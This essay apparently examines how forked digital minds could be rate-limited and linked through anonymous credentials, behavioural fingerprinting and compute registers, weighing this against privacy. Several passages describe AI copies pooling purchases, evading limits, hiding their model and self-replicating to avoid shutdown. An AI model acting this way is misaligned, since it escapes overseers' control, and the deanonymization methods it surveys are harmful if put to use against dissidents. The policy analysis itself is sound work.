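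Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* lists this restriction to one request at a time among the advantages of ACT, along with the issuer's ability to cut a client off by refusing to return its change. He also reports that Cloudflare, which protects websites against hostile traffic, and Google were exploring ACT as a way to limit requests from AI agents. The specification, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, is still at an early stage. Schlesinger and Meunier (2026) published it in February as an individual draft, which carries no endorsement from the IETF, and it expires on August 17.

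The same principle can put cumulative limits on private cash. A bank could issue each customer a monthly budget for anonymous payments, separate from the money itself. To pay someone 300 from a budget of 1,000, a customer would prove in zero knowledge that at least 300 remained, and would then have 700 left. Once the budget ran out, further payments would require identification. This would keep everyday spending private while stopping anyone from moving a large sum in many small anonymous payments. Copies of a digital mind would share the budget, just as they share the coins, because both are tokens that work only once.

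### Sites that trust other sites

A limit on each credential means little if a buyer can keep getting new ones. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, July 2026), a proposal by employees of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, would let websites rely on each other's knowledge of a visitor. A site that already knows the visitor, called an anchor, grants an endorsement. The visitor redeems it with another site's moderator, the party that controls access there, and receives a credential with a hidden state. The moderator learns that one of the anchors it trusts vouched for the visitor, but not which one. At each visit, the moderator can test whether the state meets its policy, then raise or lower the visitor's access without learning anything more about the state.

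*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), the companion draft, describes two ways to make endorsements. In one, the anchor signs a nullifier that it can't see. In the other, the visitor uses an existing digital document and computes a nullifier from the current epoch and a secret in that document. Each document then allows one endorsement per epoch, even if its issuer doesn't know about MoLE. But if the issuer doesn't limit how many documents it gives each person, there is no limit on each person's endorsements either.

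The architecture covers AI agents that browse for a user. The agent shows the user's credential, and if the agent misbehaves, the moderator can reduce that credential's access, so the user bears the consequences without the site learning who they are. Schlesinger (2026) reported that participants at a May workshop in London, where the design took shape, saw AI agents in browsers as just another kind of program acting for a user. The draft also allows agents to have their own anchors and credentials.

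According to Schlesinger and colleagues, a malicious user who can make X requests before losing a credential, and who holds E endorsements, can make at most X × E requests. Anchors must therefore ration endorsements, and for digital minds they have to notice when five new customers are copies of an old one.

### Penalties for an unknown buyer

These limits take effect when someone tries to spend too much. Often a seller learns only weeks later that a purchase was part of something harmful, and by then the anonymous buyer is gone. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft that relied on ARC, accepts this as a drawback of anonymity. It would let a site limit each agent's requests but not keep a list of banned agents or audit a particular agent's behavior.

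*zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) shows that a moderator can penalize clients after they act while keeping them anonymous. Each client stores its own record, which might hold a reputation score, a count of warnings or a ban. The client keeps the record secret but publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which prevents later tampering. With every action, the client gives the moderator a one-time callback, which the moderator can use later to impose a penalty.

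Suppose a buyer orders 30 units, and a month later the seller finds that the delivery address was false. The seller posts a 20-point penalty on a public board, addressed to the callback from that order. Before its next purchase, the buyer must prove in zero knowledge that it has checked the board and applied every penalty addressed to it. If its score has fallen from 60 to 40 and the shop requires 50, the buyer can't prove that its score is high enough. The seller never learns who the buyer is or which other orders it made.

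A copy might try to avoid the penalty by going back to an earlier version of its record. Every update reveals a one-time number that retires the old version, so only one copy can continue from any given version. If sibling copies share one record, a ban on one applies to all. To continue separately after a fork, they would need a rule for splitting the record that also passes on penalties for purchases made before the fork.

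Bans can also work across several services. With Rosenberg, Maller and Miers's *SNARKBlock* (2021), a user proves that none of the entries on a blocklist came from their own earlier posts. The platforms that share the list can't link the user's accounts or tell that a particular person is blocked. SNARKBlock also reduces the server's work for each proof, which in earlier systems grew in proportion to the length of the list and was a serious burden for a large service that blocks thousands of users a day.

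Neither system is ready for use by a shop that sells dangerous materials. The *Artifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025) comes with a warning that the software is for performance testing only and is full of security vulnerabilities.

### Harms that a counter cannot catch

A counter can limit how much of one thing a lineage buys. It does not help when the danger comes from a combination, such as material A from one seller and material B from another, or one copy reading confidential records and another sending them out. Each act uses a separate allowance and stays well within it.

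If someone already knows that A and B are dangerous together, the sellers can require the same nullifier for both, so that a lineage can make only one purchase from the pair each year. A farmer who needs A twice would have to apply for an exception. The approach also scales poorly, because a catalogue of 1,000 products contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, and most of the dangerous combinations may not be on anyone's list. It is even harder to apply to questions put to a chatbot, which have no catalogue.

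Lineages can also pool what they buy. Two unrelated minds with 99 units each have 198 between them, and the cryptography is designed to hide any sign that they are cooperating. The 2006 scheme does discourage lending secrets, because the lender risks exposure if the borrower reuses a token. That risk might deter a human from lending to a stranger, but it would not deter lineages with the same goals, because they have good reason to use each other's tokens carefully.

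All of these schemes also assume that someone has issued the first credential to the right applicant, which is still the weakest step for copyable minds.

Anonymity also has practical limits. If only ten digital minds hold a credential for a particular shop, each purchase has at most ten possible buyers, even if the cryptography is sound. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that software could refuse to use a credential until enough other people hold one. They also warn that network addresses and response times can link visits even when the cryptography does not. For instance, if a visitor redeems an endorsement and shows the new credential a second later, the timing effectively links the two. Five copies that order from the same data centre within a minute could be linked in a similar way.

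### Opening an identity by committee

A seller may accept anonymous buyers more readily if a buyer can be identified after a serious crime. With threshold opening, each purchase includes the buyer's encrypted identity, and the decryption key is split among a group of trustees. A set number of them must cooperate to decrypt the identity.

The key can be split with the same geometry as the double-spending tags. Suppose the key is 5, the height of the line 5 + 3z at z = 0, and three trustees get the line's heights at z = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. A single trustee learns nothing about the key, because a line through one point can have any height at z = 0. Any two trustees can draw the line and find the key. Replacing the line with a curve lets the rule require three trustees out of five, or any other number. In practice, each trustee can use its piece to partly decrypt the message,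 so nobody has to assemble the whole key.

The buyer must prove in zero knowledge that the identity it encrypts is the one in its signed credential, so that it can't encrypt a false name. Camenisch and colleagues say that adding a trustee who can revoke anonymity would add only a few exponentiations per transaction. Their basic scheme leaves the trustee out because it could identify every user, including those who had followed the rules.

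Splitting the key reduces that danger but does not remove it. If any three of five trustees can open a purchase, three who are corrupt or who answer to the same government can open every purchase, and the buyers may never find out. Requiring all five protects buyers better but lets a single trustee block a murder investigation by refusing or by losing its piece. The choice of trustees matters as much as their number, since five departments of one ministry offer little more protection than one.

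The trustees could also decrypt only a pseudonym, which would show whether two suspicious purchases came from the same lineage, and require a separate decision to identify that lineage. Whether they reveal a name or a pseudonym, someone must first suspect a particular purchase. Neither the seller of A nor the seller of B has any reason to request decryption, and if the trustees decrypted every purchase to search for dangerous combinations, they would be running an ordinary surveillance system.

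### Adding up records that nobody sees

Secure multiparty computation could search for such combinations without showing anyone the records. It lets several parties compute an agreed result from their combined data, with each learning only that result.

Suppose two sellers have each sold 75 units to the same hidden buyer. Each seller splits its figure into two random parts that add up to 75 once any thousands are dropped. The first seller sends 612 to one server and 463 to another, and the second sends 208 and 867. On their own, the numbers each server receives reveal nothing about the sales. The first server's total is 820, and the second's is 330 after dropping a thousand. These add up to 1,150, or 150 without the thousand, which is the buyer's total from both sellers. More elaborate protocols can reveal only whether the total is higher than 100, or check whether the same buyer has bought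 both A and B.

The computation needs a way to match purchases by the same buyer. Each purchase could carry an encrypted pseudonym that is the same at every shop and that no single party can read. If the servers found a match that broke a rule, they could pass the encrypted identity to the trustees, who would then have a specific reason to decrypt it. Together, these two tools would handle known combinations better than a counter.

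They would also require a good deal of trust. The two servers must not share what they receive, because together they could reconstruct everything. The sellers must enter their real sales. Someone must also approve the rules, since a system that can find everyone who bought A and B can just as easily find everyone who bought two particular books. Even permitted answers can leak information. If a total is below the limit before a purchase and above it afterwards, anyone who knows the size of that purchase learns roughly how much the buyer already had.

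Such systems are further from use than anonymous tokens. The MoLE architecture's section on private measurement contains only a note to discuss how moderators might learn each anchor's rate of abuse. That would help them choose which anchors to trust, but it wouldn't tell them what any one lineage had put together. A joint computation finds only the patterns someone has specified, and only among purchases that carry the same hidden pseudonym. If a mind obtained two first credentials, or two lineages agreed to split the purchases, the servers would find no match.

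## Linking copies by how they behave

If a mind obtains two first credentials, no shared pseudonym reveals that both belong to it. But its copies may still write alike, place orders at the same times or pay from the same account. An observer can compare these traces without the mind's cooperation, so this method also works on minds that never enrolled in any scheme. However, it yields only probabilities, which are harder to interpret for copies than for people.

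### Traces that accounts leave

Stylometry identifies authors by habits they rarely notice, such as how often they use common words and how they build sentences. Other methods compare accounts' topics, activity times, connections and payments. Two accounts can match on any of these for innocent reasons.

| Trace | What an observer compares | Innocent reason for two digital minds to match |
|---|---|---|
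| Writing style | Common words, sentence structure, punctuation | Same model, or instructions from the same template |
| Content | Facts, interests and experiences in the texts | Owners in the same trade |
| Timing | When accounts act and how fast they react | Both react to the same event |
| Network | Addresses and technical details of connections | Same data centre or reseller |
| Payment | Cards, bank accounts, wallets | Same employer or payment service |
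| Model fingerprint | Choices that differ from model to model | Same model |

A match means little until the observer knows how often unrelated accounts match. If 10 percent of accounts share a popular link, the chance that two unrelated accounts both share it is 1 percent. If one account in a thousand shares an obscure link, the chance is one in a million. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) build a statistical test on this idea that adjusts for how active each account is and how popular each item is. They tried it on nine sets of accounts from known information operations, more than 152,000 accounts in all. Combining evidence from several kinds of behaviour improved detection, though results varied between operations.

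The one-in-a-million figure assumes that unrelated accounts choose independently. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of online manipulation, describes a similar assumption as central to the field, that legitimate users behave in somewhat unique ways. Instances of one AI model may instead behave alike, and if the model tends to pick the obscure link, thousands of innocent accounts will share it.

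Linking accounts by their behavior can easily mislead. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of the AI-agent site Moltbook, found one message posted 2,411 times under 136 names and called it the largest coordinated operation on the site. But the message was a fixed-format command for creating a digital token called CLAW, so people who each wanted some of the tokens would have posted the same text without coordinating.

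*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classed 115,232 of 174,458 Moltbook agents as "puppets" because they triggered at least one of four signals. A manual check of 200 of them confirmed 94 percent. The signal for posting several times less than a second apart flagged 98,504 agents. Such rapid posting shows that software controlled these accounts, but not that one operator ran several of them. The signal that required more than ten agents to post in the same thread within five seconds flagged only 27.

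### Recognising people by what they say

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identify people mainly by what they write about rather than by their writing style. They tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the correct answers were known. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, and an AI agent then searched the web for the person. The agent named the right person for 226 users and the wrong person for 25, at $1 to $4 per profile.

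A larger experiment matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A language model summarised each account, a search picked the 100 most similar summaries, and stronger models chose the most likely candidate or gave no answer. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of answers were correct, the method found 45.1 percent of the matches, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical method.

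Lermen and colleagues also split each Reddit user's history into two parts, separated by a year, and treated them as different accounts. At the same 99 percent precision (the share of answers that are correct), the method matched a third of the pairs. This is perhaps the closest human equivalent to recognising two copies a year after a fork.

These figures probably overstate how many truly anonymous people the method would find. Someone who links to their own LinkedIn profile may not be trying hard to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that a person keeps apart. In a more realistic test, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published with some details removed. The researchers judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, but they had no certain way to check.

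The method found a much larger share of users when it had more text to compare. Using only film discussions, and at 90 percent precision, it found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### Fingerprinting the model

Other researchers try to identify the model behind an agent. In *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026), a website asks visiting agents multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. When asked to pick a colour of the rainbow in 20 separate trials, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and Claude-Sonnet-5 always chose blue. Ten such questions distinguished 25 models with 99.0 percent accuracy. The answer patterns also carried over to four common agent programs, where 30 answers distinguished seven models with 99.7 percent accuracy.

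A website can also be used to identify a model from its behavior, without asking it any questions. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and pauses of 14 models as they looked things up on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. They identified the models with an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, of up to 96 percent. But accuracy fell to near chance when they changed the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The method was also poor at detecting models it had not been trained on. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, the method was worse than guessing at flagging it as unfamiliar on three of four datasets.

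In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of the same weakness. They gave coding agents small tasks that showed whether they checked their edits, how they recovered from a temporary failure, and what they did when the instructions conflicted with the tests. From these behaviors, the researchers identified 24 known models with 91 to 99 percent accuracy, depending on the harness. Accuracy dropped to about 80 percent when they also had to decide whether a model was known at all.

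Defenders could use such methods during an attack. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that require an intruder to do something revealing, such as write a short record of a change, before it receives fake credentials. Models write such texts in recognisable styles, and combining style with what the agents said about themselves identified the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time. Agents instructed to conceal their model still left useful evidence in their writing. Other clues identified the harness in 92 percent of runs. For example, some harnesses mask passwords before the model reads them, so the agent later tries to log in with the masked version.

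Pasquini and colleagues say they aim to identify what is carrying out an attack, rather than who is behind it.

### Why a common model is not a common agent

In the rainbow test, DeepSeek chose red in all 20 trials, although the trials were separate runs with no shared plan. A seller that grouped buyers by such answers would in effect be counting by model weights, so unrelated buyers using the same model would share one total. If the seller asked only that question, the total would also include buyers using Qwen-3.7-Flash, another company's model, which chose red in all 20 of its trials too.

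Suppose a shop has a million accounts. Five belong to copies that are stockpiling a restricted material, and 200,000, including those five, use the same commercial assistant. Even a test that always identified the model behind an account would only narrow the search to those 200,000. The chance that any one of them belonged to the five copies would rise from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 40,000.

A model test can also wrongly separate accounts from the same lineage, because a lineage may use several models. A copy that gets new weights keeps its memories and plans but may lose its old fingerprint. Wang and colleagues note that a provider can send an agent's requests to different models behind the scenes, so that the agent's behaviour is a mix of theirs. They also caution that matching behaviour does not establish that two systems have the same weights.

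Style has a similar problem, because it comes partly from the instructions an owner writes. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise 50 AI agents on Moltbook and 50 humans on Reddit by their writing. It identified the right agent 89.6 percent of the time and the right human 45.8 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. With only ten texts per author, the figures were 80.0 and 30.4 percent.

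The experiment recognised accounts, not owners or lineages, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that agents are easier to link than people. Goyal and colleagues had no data on which model or instructions each agent used. They also found that most agents wrote in a similar style, while a few had very unusual styles that were easy to spot. An account with a common style could resemble hundreds of unrelated accounts.

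The most distinctive thing forked copies share is what their founder learned before the fork. Two accounts that both mention the same unlisted warehouse and failed delivery are more likely to have a common past than two that merely sound alike. Content may therefore be better evidence of lineage than style or a model fingerprint, at least until the copies' experiences diverge. This is an inference from how copying works, since these experiments tested people and models, not forked minds. But two agents may also know the same facts because one told the other or because they work for the same owner.

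### Tracing 24,000 accounts to three companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that the company attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The accounts had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic accused the three companies of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers.

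The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, and many of the requests looked ordinary. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst. But the requests stood out because hundreds of accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other firms that had seen the same actors. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

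Several of these traces come from outside the model, which makes them more useful for linking copies. Two strangers who use the same assistant often write alike but rarely share a payment card. Network traces are less specific than payment cards. Anthropic reports that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Grouping accounts by reseller would have included those customers.

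Anthropic also says it used request data to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that data from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic published neither its records nor an estimate of how many accounts it wrongly linked. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, Anthropic made similar accusations against seven Chinese labs. According to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with traffic peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

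Anthropic could see every prompt, payment and connection on its own service. A seller with five orders of 30 units would have far less data to compare.

### One hundred accounts in a million

Even an accurate test produces mostly false matches when the target accounts are rare. Suppose 100 of a shop's 1,000,000 accounts belong to one actor. The shop already knows one of them and tests the other accounts for similarity to it. For simplicity, count all 100 as still to be found. The test flags 90 percent of the actor's accounts and 0.1 percent of the rest.

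It flags 90 of the actor's accounts and about 1,000 of the 999,900 others (0.1 percent), so only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts belong to the actor. If the shop closed every flagged account, it would shut out about eleven innocent customers for each of the actor's accounts it closed.

Without a known account to start from, the shop would have to compare every pair. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and in 4,950 of them both accounts belong to the actor. With the same error rates per pair, the test would find 4,455 true links and about 500 million false ones.

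A second test might help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, applying it to the 1,090 flagged accounts would leave 81 true matches and one false one. But mistakes about copies are often not independent. If the 1,000 innocent accounts matched because they use the same assistant as the actor, a second test that also picks up the assistant's habits may flag nearly all of them again. The second test therefore needs to use a different kind of trace, such as payments.

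Lermen and colleagues express the effect of rarity in a formula:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + π · FMR + (1 − π) · FPIR)

Here π is the share of searches for which a true match exists. TPR is how often the method finds that match, and FMR is how often it picks a wrong one instead. FPIR is how often it returns a match when none exists. In the shop, π is 0.0001, TPR is 0.9, FPIR is 0.001 and FMR is not used, which again gives about 8 percent.

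A stricter threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even when only one search in 10,000 has a match, their method could find about 9 percent of matches at 90 percent precision. A test that did as well for the shop would find nine of the actor's accounts and flag one innocent customer.

That estimate is fragile because the experiment included only about 5,000 users without a match. A single false match among them would have pushed the estimated precision at this base rate below 34 percent, so the estimate must come from a threshold that produced none. But zero false matches among 5,000 users is consistent with a true false-match rate as high as about 0.06 percent, and at that rate fewer than 2 percent of the matches would be correct. Lermen and colleagues warn that results at such low base rates vary widely.

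### Examining everyone to find a few

To find the 100 accounts, the shop has to examine everyone else's behaviour too. A person who has done nothing wrong can't opt out by refusing a credential, because the method uses traces they leave anyway. They may also never learn that a test flagged them.

The same tools can unmask people who depend on anonymity. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use them to identify dissidents, journalists and activists, and that whistleblowers and abuse survivors are also at risk. At $1 to $4 per profile, investigating a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million, which many governments could afford.

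These people may be easier to find than a forked mind. A dissident who has written under one pen name for years has left hundreds of posts about places, work and events, while each of the five copies placed only one order. The film experiment suggests that the longer record is much more revealing, so a tool justified by the danger of copies might work best against human writers.

Investigators can reduce false matches by testing only the accounts that could have been involved. Suppose 2,000 of the million accounts bought the restricted material, including all 100 of the actor's. Testing only those 2,000 would still find 90 of the actor's accounts, but would flag only about two of the 1,900 innocent buyers. Lermen and colleagues also found a larger share of true matches in smaller pools. At 90 percent precision, their method found 68.3 percent among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent among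 89,000.

Copies weaken this reply somewhat. If all the false matches come from the 200,000 accounts that use the actor's assistant, the error rate within that group is 0.5 percent rather than 0.1 percent. If all the innocent buyers also use that assistant, the test will flag about ten of them instead of two, which is still far fewer than 1,000.

Limiting the behavioural test to suspects only means something if the suspicion comes from a source other than the test. A purchase of the material or a delivery to a suspicious warehouse could justify a comparison. If a shop tested all its customers and then called the flagged ones suspects, it would have searched everyone. The grounds for suspicion also have to be narrow, since "uses the same assistant" would make suspects of 200,000 people.

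Stored records are harder to limit. Investigators can compare what suspects did last year only if someone kept records before anyone was under suspicion, which usually means keeping them for every customer. If the shop starts recording only once suspicion arises, it protects its other customers but has no record of earlier activity, including any purchases made soon after the fork. It could compromise by deleting records after a few months. It would also need some data on ordinary customers to learn how often innocent accounts match, though it could keep frequencies instead of individual histories.

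Someone outside the investigation would have to approve each search and check the logs afterwards, because software that can compare 2,000 accounts can also compare a million. Controls on the AI models are unlikely to be enough. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI providers could reliably block deanonymization, since each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They suggest platforms restrict bulk access to user data, which would at least make it harder for outsiders to search all users.

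Even an approved match should only be a reason to investigate further. Before refusing five customers, the seller could check whether their orders went to the same place and give the customers a chance to explain. None of these limits protects a dissident from a government that treats dissent as grounds for suspicion, or from anyone who collects public posts and runs the comparison in private.

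## Whether linkage can be required without identifying everyone

Any rule that makes copies linkable faces an objection in the form of a dilemma. Either society leaves distributed harm uncaught, or it builds a system that can unmask anyone. The argument runs as follows:

1. A monitor can catch harm built up from harmless-looking acts only by linking the acts that share a source.
2. It can link them only if the source carries a persistent identifier.
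3. An identifier attached to enough actions eventually reveals who holds it.
4. So a society that links actions well enough to catch distributed harm also makes nearly everyone identifiable.

A civil libertarian might conclude that society should tolerate the harm, while a security official might conclude that it should give up anonymity. Anyone who wants both safety and anonymity has to show that one of the premises is false.

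### Adding up by target

Monitors can count actions by something other than their source, such as the account they target. Suppose 500 copies try to guess the password to one account, and each makes two guesses. A website that allows each visitor five wrong guesses will not detect the attack. If it counts wrong guesses per account instead, it can lock the account after the tenth, without knowing how many visitors were involved.

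The copies could respond by each trying the same common password once on a different set of 20 accounts. Each of the 10,000 accounts then gets only one guess, and a wrong one looks like a typing mistake. If one customer in 500 uses that password, the copies get into 20 accounts. To notice this, the website would have to count how often each password is tried across all accounts. Locking accounts also lets anyone shut a customer out by guessing wrong ten times on purpose.

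Adding up by material works similarly. If five copies each order a fifth of a dangerous gene from a company that makes DNA, software that tries to join recent orders could detect the gene, whatever names the buyers used. It would miss pieces ordered from another company and detect only genes already listed as dangerous.

A seller could also total orders by delivery address. If the five orders of 30 units all go to one warehouse, the seller would count 150 units. But the copies could use five addresses, and a block of flats where 100 residents bought one unit each would look like a single large buyer. An address is also a strong clue to who lives there, so this method can identify people more directly than a pseudonym would.

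These methods work best when the harmful acts have to come together in one place, such as an account or a building. They help little when the harm comes from the false appearance of a crowd. Larkin and DiResta report that floods of AI-generated comments, some in the tens of thousands, have swayed local government decisions. A council can see that 20,000 comments concern the same proposal, but it needs to know how many people are behind them.

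Reid and colleagues discuss a broader method, which involves mapping which agents influence which others and looking for dangerous concentrations of capability. They say the infrastructure to do this in open environments does not exist. Such a map would also record who deals with whom, so it would bring back much of the privacy problem.

### How long an identifier has to last

Linking actions does not require a persistent identifier when someone can state the limit in advance. For example, anonymous credentials can limit a lineage to buying 99 units a year, and no one can link two of its purchases unless it reuses a token.

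The claim is much more plausible for dangers that nobody foresaw. Suppose investigators learn in June that people can turn a common cleaning product into a poison. They will want to know who has bought a lot of it since January, which they could find out if buyers had used persistent pseudonyms but not if the purchases were unlinkable.

Whether an identifier reveals its holder depends on how many actions are linked to it. To single out one person among 8 billion, an observer has to halve the number of candidates 33 times. If each linked action rules out seven in eight of the remaining candidates, which is three halvings, eleven actions are enough. After three actions, about 16 million candidates remain. Real clues overlap, so it usually takes more than eleven, and the observer also needs other records to compare the actions with. But an identifier that someone uses for years will be linked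 to far more than eleven actions.

Digital minds may be easier to single out than humans because there may be fewer of them. Among 1,000 lineages, four such actions would usually be enough to identify one. Copies that share an identifier also add to the same record, so a large lineage could become identifiable within a few hours.

A seller could give each buyer a new identifier every month, which would keep the records short. But a buyer could then stay under a limit of 100 units while collecting 99 a month, or 1,188 a year. Lowering the limit to 8 units a month would keep the yearly total under 100, but would turn away an honest customer who needed 30 units at once.

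A system meant to catch every kind of distributed harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, therefore faces the dilemma. The dilemma is much weaker if the system covers only a short list of known dangers, each with its own limit.

### When names were not enough

American experience with cold medicine casts doubt on another of the argument's assumptions, that identifying everyone would at least stop the harm. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, is also used to make methamphetamine. HBW Insight (2014) reports that the Combat Meth Act limited each buyer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month, and required shops to check identification and record every sale. Some states also linked the shops' logbooks electronically. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Prescription-only Pseudoephedrine Approach Working, GAO Reports* (2013), the linked systems can block a buyer who has reached the limit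 and help the police find drug laboratories.

Drug makers got around the limits by "smurfing", or recruiting people to each buy the legal maximum and pooling the purchases. Ten recruits could collect 90 grams a month under their real names. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) said in an interview about its findings that boxes bought for $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100.

GAO found that electronic tracking had helped enforce the limits but had not reduced laboratory incidents. Incidents fell until 2007, after the first restrictions on sales, and then rose again. GAO attributed the rise mainly to smurfing and to a new method of making small batches, so failure to link purchases does not explain all of it. According to Drug Store News' *GAO issues report on the impact PSE sales restrictions have* (2013), requiring a prescription appeared to have helped reduce incidents.

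Forked copies could do the same thing more cheaply, because nobody has to recruit or pay them. But they have a common origin, so a limit shared by the whole lineage would stop them, even though a limit per person did not stop the smurfs. A shared limit would not stop a mind that hired humans or worked with other lineages. Requiring a prescription helps in those cases because each buyer needs a reason that a doctor will accept, and it is harder to come up with many such reasons than many names. However, it also means that anyone who wants the medicine for a blocked nose has to see a doctor.

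### Where someone can refuse

A credential limits an agent only if someone refuses to deal with agents that lack one. Agents that people host themselves can go without one, but a rule can still constrain them when they need something another party controls.

Most trade passes through a few payment networks. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a cardholder authorise an AI agent to buy things. Reid and colleagues report that the merchant and the banks on both sides can tell that an agent made the purchase. A network could also require a credential that counts all of an agent's copies together. This requirement would cover a wide range of activity, but payment records reveal people's medicines, donations and reading. Someone whom the network refuses may also be unable to buy food. The requirement would miss cash payments and any copy that borrows a human's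 card.

Sellers of controlled materials are a narrower checkpoint. Many already ask for a licence, and a customer they wrongly refuse loses access to one product rather than to the whole economy.

Fabricators, such as machine shops and DNA makers, can check both the design and the customer. But as the machines get cheaper, more people will own one and be able to use it without these checks.

Physical actuators are the parts of a machine that move things, such as a robot's arm or a valve at a waterworks. A valve's controller could reject any command that came without a valid credential, which would stop copies that had broken into the network. Old equipment would still accept commands from anyone, though, and a mind could pay a human to turn the valve by hand.

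The law can also refuse to recognize transactions made without a required credential. Under the proposal by Arbel and colleagues for companies run by AI systems, a contract made without the company's digital certificate would not bind the company. Such a rule matters to an agent that wants to own property or enforce a deal, but it would not deter one that wants to break into a server.

Online speech has no comparable checkpoint. If one website requires a credential, people can post on another, and a government can prevent this only by controlling every site its citizens can reach.

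### Counting copies by their computing power

A digital mind can go without money or materials, but as Arbel and colleagues note, an AI cannot run without computing power. Compute registration would use this dependence to count copies.

A register might require every data centre above a certain size to record the minds it hosts. The owner would present the lineage's credential before starting a process, and the data centre would add one to that lineage's count, then subtract one when the process stops. If a mind forks, the data centre has to copy its memory into a new process, so it is well placed to record the fork. The data centre could then report only the totals to a central office, or only the lineages that exceed their permitted number of copies.

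Such a register could help with issuing the first credential, the weakest step in anonymous limits. An issuer that knew about the fork could give the five copies one shared allowance instead of five separate ones. The register could also expose what Reid and colleagues call rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. The agent's owner may believe these copies stopped long ago. Reid and colleagues suggest caps on an agent's resources, population and total spending, and a register would help enforce the population cap.

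Minds are harder to count than chips. Suppose a mind needs eight chips to run at full speed. A data centre with 8,000 chips could then run 1,000 minds at once, but it could run 10,000 if each mind was active only a tenth of the time. The number of chips therefore limits the total amount of thinking but not the number of minds. The operator's software could give a better count, but then the register would depend on the operator's honesty or on attestation.

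Counting only the copies that run at the same time would also miss copies that take turns. The five buyers could use one machine on five different days, and the register's count would never exceed one. To catch this, the data centre would have to record every start, including those for the many short conversations people have with ordinary AI assistants.

Even bare totals would show how many digital workers a company uses and when it takes on more. A record of when and where an emulated person's process ran would show every hour she had been awake. But the register would not show what any copy did, and a seller still couldn't tell which five customers were copies unless each carried a mark the register had issued.

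A register would also miss many copies. If it covered home computers, it would list nearly everyone, but if it left them out, small minds could run there unseen, and more minds will fit on such machines as software becomes more efficient. Other countries might not keep a register at all, and a lineage could run four of its five copies there. Copies on hijacked computers would also go unregistered. Even a complete register would have given no warning of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself was running the agents, and they would have been listed as thousands of authorised instances.

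### South Korea's real-name rule

The best-documented attempt to require linkage for online speech is a 2007 South Korean law that made large websites verify the identity of anyone who posted on their message boards. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, reports that the law followed a series of celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments. Although it became known as a real-name law, users had to reveal their identity only to the website, not to the public.

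The details are in the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), an English translation of the ruling that ended the law. The law covered 35 websites in 2007 and 167 in 2010, after the government extended it to any site with 100,000 daily users. Most sites had credit agencies check a user's name against details such as a resident registration number, the national ID number. Sites had to keep the identity data until six months after a post came down, or indefinitely if it stayed up.

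In July 2011 hackers broke into Nate, a search engine, and Cyworld, a social network. IEEE Spectrum's *Hackers Get Personal Information on 35 Million South Korean Users* reports that they took names, phone numbers, email addresses, and encrypted passwords and registration numbers. According to Inside Privacy's *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users*, the real-name law made the breach worse. The law may not explain everything the sites had stored, because the regulator treated social networks as private spaces outside its scope.

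The court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It accepted that the government had a legitimate aim and that identity checks could serve it, but objected that the rule treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". The regulator's own research had found no evidence that abusive posts fell significantly, and some users had moved to foreign websites. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post at all, while a wrongdoer could use someone else's name and number. The court thought the police could usually trace offenders through internet addresses and that sites could remove illegal posts.

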